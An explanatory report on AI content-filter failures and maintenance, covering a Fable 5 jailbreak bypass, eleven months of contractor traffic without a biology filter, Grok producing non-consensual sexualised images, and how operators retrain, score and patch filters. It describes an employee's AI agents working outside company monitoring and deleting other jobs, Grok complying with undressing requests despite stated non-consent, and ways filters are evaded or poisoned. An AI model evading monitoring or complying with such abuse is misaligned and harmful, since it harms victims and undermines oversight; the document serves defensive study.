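Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. By then, Anthropic and several partners had begun drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

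Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Like a benchmark score, that figure measures performance against a known attack and is little help in predicting how the classifier will handle the next one. Anthropic also reports that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is surprising, because the government had found the old ones alarming less than three weeks earlier.

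The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the increase, but even a small one would add up over a long coding session. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

### Eleven months without a biology filter

Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any of its contractors' traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those filters, until April 2026. Outside vendors hire these contractors to talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

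The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The reviewers therefore saw no flags, as they would have if nobody had asked a dangerous question. When Microsoft's filter fails to run, by contrast, the returned data contain an error message.

Anthropic did not know the contractors. The vendors vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

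The conversations still existed, so Anthropic could search them. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during those months and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
| People red-teaming the models | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
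| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that substantial help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

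This is reassuring, but the search covered only what people typed, so like an input classifier it couldn't detect harm that appeared only in the models' replies. It was also far more selective than a live filter. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, more than 50 times the number of transcripts Sonnet 5 picked out. The comparison is rough, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and the contractors' conversations weren't ordinary traffic. Still, a search that returns so few results is better at finding blatant requests than carefully worded ones.

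The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the evidence. A contractor whose job was to ask for forbidden material could most easily have passed off a real attempt as work, and Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got such a job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If 34 of them had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The sample makes widespread abuse of the role unlikely, but it can't rule out a few cases.

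How much a few cases would matter depends on what the attacker lacks. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that someone stuck on one step could gain a great deal from a single conversation. Willison made a similar point about the first bug bounty. Anthropic's argument from short conversations is stronger when the attacker is a novice who needs help throughout.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February, while the filters were still off, and didn't consider the contractors' platforms in it. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that other, similar faults exist without its knowledge.

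The August report gives some support to that conclusion. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, again with no biology filter blocking requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes. In a separate case, an employee's AI agents worked outside the company's monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff noticed only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs.

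thezvi draws a practical lesson from the gap: if someone claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance that the person found a route where they weren't running. Paid attack trials test the normal route. None of the hours that participants spent on Anthropic's bounties could have revealed that the contractors' route had no filter.

### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Users could publicly ask it to alter a photograph, and it would post the result as a reply. In early January 2026, people were using it thousands of times an hour to undress people in photographs without their consent, according to industry watchdogs cited in Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Most of the reported victims were women, and some were children.

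xAI hasn't explained in detail which checks it had in place. After reports that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, the company called the problem "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Few people have the skill or patience for a jailbreak, so thousands of images an hour suggest that ordinary requests were enough. Whatever filters xAI was running, they evidently didn't reliably stop a user from combining a real person's photograph with a request to undress that person.

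Harmful weapons requests are hard to filter because they are rare, whereas abusive requests to Grok were common. But Grok's permissive rules, which included a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, made filtering harder. A service that bans all sexual images only has to recognise nudity, but one that allows some of them also has to determine whether the person shown is real. A classifier cannot determine from a picture whether that person consented. The safest rule is to refuse every sexualised edit of a photograph of a real person, although this also blocks people who want to edit pictures of themselves.

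xAI tightened access in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. This probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but it was not a content filter, since anyone who paid could still make the same request.

On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the change as a response to a global backlash. X also promised further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name those places. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, called the announcement "a welcome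 development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to LexisNexis.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested the new limits with dozens of prompts. The Independent reported that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale, but the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters had told it that the people shown didn't consent, were vulnerable or would be humiliated. A filter normally has to infer whether someone consented, but some of these requests stated that the person hadn't. An input classifier enforcing a rule against such images could have acted on the text alone.

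xAI didn't answer detailed questions about the results and sent a stock reply that accused the "legacy media" of lying. The test shows that the restrictions left a serious hole, but a few dozen prompts by reporters looking for failures can't show how often ordinary users got through it.

Later reporting suggests a partial improvement. Months after the promise, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. It also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be computer-generated. Users often got past the filters by avoiding explicit words, which is also a way around keyword lists. But researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and fewer such pictures were appearing on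 X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation, which is indirect evidence that the filters were stopping some of them.

### Detection, coverage and policy

A better classifier would have helped in only one of these incidents, and there it would have prevented little harm. The share of harmful material that a filter stops is

$$\text{share stopped} = c \times r \times d$$

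Here *c* is the share of harmful material that a running filter checks, *r* is the share of the checked material that the operator has told the filter to block, and *d* is the share of the material it was told to block that the classifier recognises. Benchmarks and attack trials mostly measure *d*.

Fable 5's filter was running, but it failed to detect the requests Anthropic wanted it to block. Anthropic could fix this by retraining it. The contractors' platforms had a coverage failure because *c* was zero, so even a perfect classifier would not have stopped any requests there.

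Grok failed mainly because of xAI's policy, which allowed a broad range of sexual images. xAI announced a specific block on undressing real people only after the abuse had spread. The Reuters test suggests that coverage was also a problem, since the January block appeared to work on the public account but not in the chatbot. Outsiders don't know which filters ran in the chatbot, so they can't tell whether a filter was missing or lenient.

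Suppose a filter checks 90% of harmful traffic, its rules forbid all of that traffic, and its classifier recognises 95% of what it checks. The filter stops 85.5% of harmful traffic. Improving the classifier's recognition rate to 99% would raise that to 89.1%, while checking all the traffic would raise it to 95%. The gap in coverage matters even more if attackers learn about it, because they can send everything through the unchecked part.

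The three incidents also differed in how easily outsiders could discover them. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by attacking a product they could use, and anyone on X could see Grok's pictures. Nobody outside Anthropic could have measured the gap on the contractors' platforms, and the setting that caused it also removed the usual record where staff might have noticed it.

The public reaction to these incidents is a poor measure of the damage. The Fable 5 bypass led to an unprecedented export order, although the public evidence shows no harm from it. The contractor gap exposed the most dangerous subject for eleven months, but most coverage of the August report led with something else. Grok's images had by far the most known victims.

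None of the three incidents provides enough data to calculate a failure rate. The contractor gap comes closest, since it involved a known total of 133 million exchanges, but the number of harmful ones is unknown. The incidents also don't show whose filters are worst. Two of the three involve Anthropic, but one of those is public only because the company reported it. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from any rival about its own safeguards. The rivals may have had no such gaps, not found them or not disclosed them.

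## The work of keeping a filter effective

Like a spam filter, an AI content filter gets worse if nobody updates it. It needs repeated updates, and each one can introduce new faults.

### What forces updates

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a jailbreak detector trained on labelled data from the start of a period. The detector performed worse when run unchanged on later traffic. Developers cause some of the change in jailbreaks over time. When a company trains its models to resist known jailbreaks, the ones that still work are those that look different from the detector's training examples.

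A filter can also miss undisguised requests if they concern new subjects. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the updates to a commercial filter from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Fifteen new threats required an update between April and June 2026. Of the six examined in detail, three were familiar requests in disguise, and three were plainly worded requests on subjects the filter had not been trained to recognize, such as help with gambling.

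They tested existing guard models on the same six. The largest Qwen3Guard model had F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.93 on the disguises but only 0.63, 0.55 and 0.21 on the new subjects. The lowest score was for false claims about territorial sovereignty, which an operator outside China might not want to block. That gap is partly a difference in policy, and a change in law or company rules can create a similar gap overnight.

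Filters also need updates when new models and products launch. Every new chatbot needs its own probe, and the chatbot may be able to decode disguised prompts that an existing guard model can't. A launch in another country brings languages in which the filter may never have been properly tested.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with Uber's filter for its customer-facing AI agents. The filter blocks both harmful requests and requests outside an agent's job. When Uber gives an agent a new tool, some requests that were previously off-topic become legitimate, but the filter still treats them as off-topic.

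### One round of maintenance

A round starts with evidence of a failure, which can come from user complaints, paid attackers, staff who watch hacker forums, or the traffic itself. Sangfor looks for unfamiliar subjects by measuring how far each conversation's embedding lies from its ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversations that are more unusual than 99% of the training data and groups similar ones. People review a group only if it has at least 30 conversations, and decide whether it shows a new harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise.

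Someone then has to establish what the filter got wrong. At Uber, a stronger model classifies each sampled exchange without access to the filter's decision, which could bias the result. People review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues warn that neither the block rate nor the rate at which an old and a new version disagree measures how often the filter is wrong.

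The next step is to decide whether the rules or the classifier is at fault. If the rules are ambiguous, training on more examples will only reproduce the ambiguity in the classifier. Uber's classifier is an open language model that works from written lists of allowed and forbidden requests, so editing the lists is usually enough to fix the problem. In a benchmark test, one round of rewording the allowed list cut the share of forbidden messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7%, while wrongful blocks stayed at about 3.6%. The rewording drew on errors from the same benchmark, so the result probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

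A filter trained on examples needs new data. Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples per round, half of them harmless. It keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. When Ming and colleagues left the easy examples out of the gambling update, the false positive rate was 8.8% instead of 1.5%, and the filter also missed more harmful requests. In each round, Sangfor retrains the original base model on all the examples kept so far, so it can discard a bad round completely.

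Retraining a classifier changes its scores, so the old threshold no longer flags the same share of harmless conversations. The operator can run the new classifier on a large set of harmless conversations and set the threshold to flag the intended share. For a target of 0.05% and 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be at about the 50th-highest score. With only 10,000 conversations, it would be at about the fifth-highest, and the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the target to twice the target.

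Uber then tests the new version on three sets of examples: clear cases that every version must get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of real traffic. The new version has to meet preset limits on all three. Examples that prompted the change can't be used to test it, and all the variants from one attack campaign must be kept together, either for making the change or for testing it.

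Sangfor requires a new version to have an F1 of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and to lose no more than five points on any earlier one. Each version is compared only with the one before, so losing five points in every round could add up to a serious loss. This hasn't happened so far. The score on the first of the six threats fell from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five rounds.

The new version then runs in a shadow deployment. Suppose the old and new filters each flag 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, 4,500 of which are flagged by both. Reviewers can read the 1,000 exchanges that only one filter flagged to see everything that would change, but they learn nothing about harmful exchanges that both versions miss.

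At Uber, someone other than the person who prepared an update to the rules must approve it before it affects any user. The company first enforces the update on a small share of traffic and goes back to the previous version if something gets worse. Staff edit a copy of the rules, never the running version, so the version they tested is exactly the one that goes live.

### The retraining of Fable 5's biology filter

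The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier went through most of these steps, including rewritten rules, expert comments, new data and retraining. Anthropic already knew about the fault, because it had chosen the near-total block at launch rather than delay the model's release by weeks or months for a narrower classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

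Rewriting the rules was the slow part and took several weeks. A simple ban on growing dangerous microbes would stop work on live vaccines, which requires growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A ban on studying toxins would have covered the research behind captopril, a blood pressure medicine developed from a component of snake venom. The new rules were meant to allow questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and more of the questions doctors and nurses ask.

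Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, but Anthropic published no false negative rate, and the rate can't be inferred from that drop. Suppose the old classifier sent 10,000 biology requests to the weaker model, including 100 that the rules should stop, and the new one sends 1,500. Those 1,500 could include all 100 or only 70, and the drop would still be 85%.

The missing number matters more here than in most updates. The old classifier blocked nearly all biology, so it must have caught nearly every plainly worded dangerous request. Its replacement could hardly do better on those requests and may do worse, by an unknown amount.

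Anthropic published similar figures in May 2025, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold this one. According to its safeguards report for an earlier model, the classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of prompts or answers on two public sets of questions about hazardous biology and virology, and 99.7% on 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful questions. The company said it didn't aim for 100% on the public sets, which leave out the most dangerous material. Results from the same three tests on the old and new Fable classifiers would give outsiders most of the information they need.

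Further retraining may not help professional biologists much, and Anthropic is relying on verified accounts for them.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

An operator with several open jailbreak reports has to decide which to address first. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for jailbreaks related to hacking that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

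| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

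The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. They might raise it if there is no quick fix or if one output is dangerous enough by itself.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and easy to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

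By that logic, the Amazon bypass as Anthropic describes it would be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government worries that the technique might enable more than that. The draft can account for this worry only if scorers test the technique on harder tasks before settling on a zero, or use their right to raise the level. Another drawback of adding the scores is that a weak, widely known jailbreak can get the same total as a powerful one that is hard to find, even though the two call for different responses.

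Software security has used such scores for two decades, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to that experience for lessons. CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, rates how severe a flaw is, while a separate system, EPSS, estimates how likely someone is to exploit it. The CJS draft combines severity and likelihood of exploitation into one number.

A bigger difficulty is that the developer does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the shared scale but note that a company looks worse when it admits to a serious jailbreak. They also found reporting channels poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak, and both required a non-disclosure agreement for weapons-related ones. Anthropic's channel for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 was better because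 anyone could use it and could publish after agreeing on the timing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company, set a deadline for fixing the fault and publish how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and so has a stake in the outcome, but published repair times would be useful whoever collected them.

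### How quickly operators can patch

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers stop looking for an unbeatable filter and focus on blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears. They tested this by attacking three chatbots, all protected by Llama Guard 2, with six known jailbreaking methods. They gave the defence one successful example of each method. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used them to update the filter in several ways.

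The best defence was to fine-tune the guard model on the imitations together with ordinary conversations, and reset its threshold so that it refused no more than before. This cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of altered versions it hadn't seen of the six methods by a factor of more than 15. Using all the imitations rather than none reduced the average success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%.

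Another defence had a language model write text patterns, in effect an automatic keyword layer. After one example, it also did very well against the original attack methods, with a reduction of more than 15-fold, but it lost far more of its advantage when the attacks changed.

The researchers picked the altered versions in advance, so nobody in the experiment adapted to the patched filter. They also assumed that the operator could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues caution against relying on this approach where a single answer could do great harm.

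Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, although the later attackers still faced the unpatched filter. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours. Deploying it sometimes took days, and Anthropic estimated that a rapid fix would take one to ten days overall. Attacks that require a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to address.

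The value of speed is easy to calculate. If a fix takes *T* days on average after a jailbreak becomes public, and the next public jailbreak appears *G* days after the fix, the share of time in which one is available is

$$\frac{T}{T+G}$$

Anthropic expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak stays available for three days before it is fixed, one day in five means a gap of 12 days between a fix and the next jailbreak. With the same gap, fixing each jailbreak within one day would reduce the share of days from 20% to about 8%.

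Sangfor has automated most of the round. After about two hours of human work to confirm a threat and collect examples, the system takes five hours to generate data, three to check it and six to train, or 16 hours in all. Some rounds need another eight hours of corrective training. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Neither figure includes the time before staff noticed the threat.

The automated system handled 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages. Automation may therefore help least with these languages, where filters already perform worst.

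*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates its filter without retraining it. At a set interval, such as every week or month, the system searches for new research papers on jailbreaks and adds a summary of each attack to a collection that the filter uses. These updates can quickly cover published techniques, but not those that their inventors keep secret.

### How updates go wrong

The most natural source of training data is the traffic that the filter has already flagged, but this contains none of the filter's misses. Training on it alone makes the filter more confident about the kinds of content it already catches. In the hypothetical service at its middle threshold, five harmful exchanges get through among almost 10 million, so reviewers reading unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 2 million to expect to find one. More practical ways to find misses are to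 review exchanges that scored just below the threshold, run a larger classifier over stored traffic, and investigate accounts that have been flagged for something else.

People can also give dishonest feedback. If complaints about wrongful blocks automatically loosened a filter, a group of attackers could complain until it let their requests through. False reports of harm could make it block a competitor's product name. Uber limits how many examples can come from any one source, and the program that proposes rule changes can't alter labels or approve its own proposals. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation at the start of every round, partly because this makes the system hard to poison.

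*JailbreaksOverTime* reports less risk in training a detector on labels it assigned itself. This didn't corrupt the detector in the researchers' data, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for regular retraining to keep up. But slow, undirected change is an easier test than an attacker choosing examples to poison the data.

Patches tend to increase over-blocking. Anthropic's rapid fix raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, and its June patch for Fable 5 flagged ordinary coding more often. When Uber's researchers added a list of forbidden requests to their list of allowed ones, the share of forbidden messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but wrongful blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

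Such increases can add up even when each one looks negligible. If the hypothetical service's false positive rate starts at 0.05% and each patch adds 0.01 percentage points, ten patches triple the rate, and wrongful blocks rise from 5,000 to 15,000. An operator can prevent this by limiting the whole filter's false positive rate and requiring the filter to stay within that limit after each patch, which sometimes means removing an old patch that no longer stops anything.

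Updating a filter also does nothing on routes to the model where the filter doesn't run. In the May 2025 report, Anthropic committed to checking which of its products had working classifiers, yet its contractors' platforms went without one for the next eleven months. A list of products evidently isn't enough, and a stronger check is to have the filter always block a harmless test phrase, send that phrase through every route each day, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back.

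Uber rejects prompts that are too long for its filter, about 2.1% of traffic, instead of letting them through unchecked. Pal and colleagues report a lower wrongful block rate, under 1%, for the running system, so their figure presumably excludes these rejections.

### What a large operator needs

No major AI company publishes what its filters cost to maintain. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to safeguards before Fable 5, but hasn't said how many. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and planned to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class.

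Policy writers and subject experts maintain the filter's rules, red teams look for weaknesses, and engineers retrain and release the classifiers. Reviewers check samples of the classifiers' decisions, as Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes, and other staff vet users who ask for looser limits. Review can take much of the time. At two minutes each, reading the 5,095 flags in the hypothetical service would take about 170 hours.

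Training a small classifier is comparatively cheap. Sangfor's takes six hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 48 processor-hours. A round that needs corrective training takes 112 processor-hours in total. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, training costs $144 to $336, excluding the cost of running the models that write the examples. A larger classifier costs more to train, but for a busy service the main computing expense is running it on every exchange.

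Updating a filter depends on good records of its earlier decisions. For every decision, Uber stores which agent was involved, whether the filter was checking a request or a reply, the version of the rules, the result and the time taken. Recording the version lets Uber tell whether a complaint concerns a fault that an update has already fixed. The routine logs leave out what people wrote. Uber keeps some text for investigating errors, but it samples and redacts that text, restricts who can see it and deletes it after a set period.

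### What a small operator can do

A small company can start with an open guard model and skip training. Uber's filter uses a general open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with written rules. In a test on a single processor, it handled 50 checks a second and finished 90% of them within 61 milliseconds. At two checks per exchange, that is enough for about 2 million exchanges a day. It is fast partly because the rules make up about 93% of the text in each check, and the server can process them once and reuse the result.

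Choosing the smallest model available can gain little speed and block many legitimate requests. The smallest that Uber tried, with 3 billion parameters, was slightly faster than the one it chose but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, compared with at least 99%.

The company's own data matter more than its hardware. If the filter flags none of about 600 real user requests that have been checked by hand and found harmless, the company can rule out a false positive rate above 0.5%. The company also needs a collection of harmful requests, including every one that has got past the filter. It should rerun both sets whenever the rules, the threshold, the guard model or the chatbot changes. It should keep the current version of the guard model until a new one has passed these tests and spent a week or two in shadow deployment.

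At 100,000 exchanges a month and a flag rate of 0.5%, a reviewer would have 500 flags to read each month, or about 17 hours of work at two minutes per flag. One person could do that alongside other duties, with a colleague to cover absences. Users and outside researchers would also need an address where they can report problems.

Such a company will rarely notice a new jailbreak by itself and depends on the guard model's developer for updates, which may come late or never. Attackers can also download the same guard model and practise on it in private. It is therefore worth setting limits early on what each account can do and what the chatbot can reach, because those limits still apply after someone gets past the filter.
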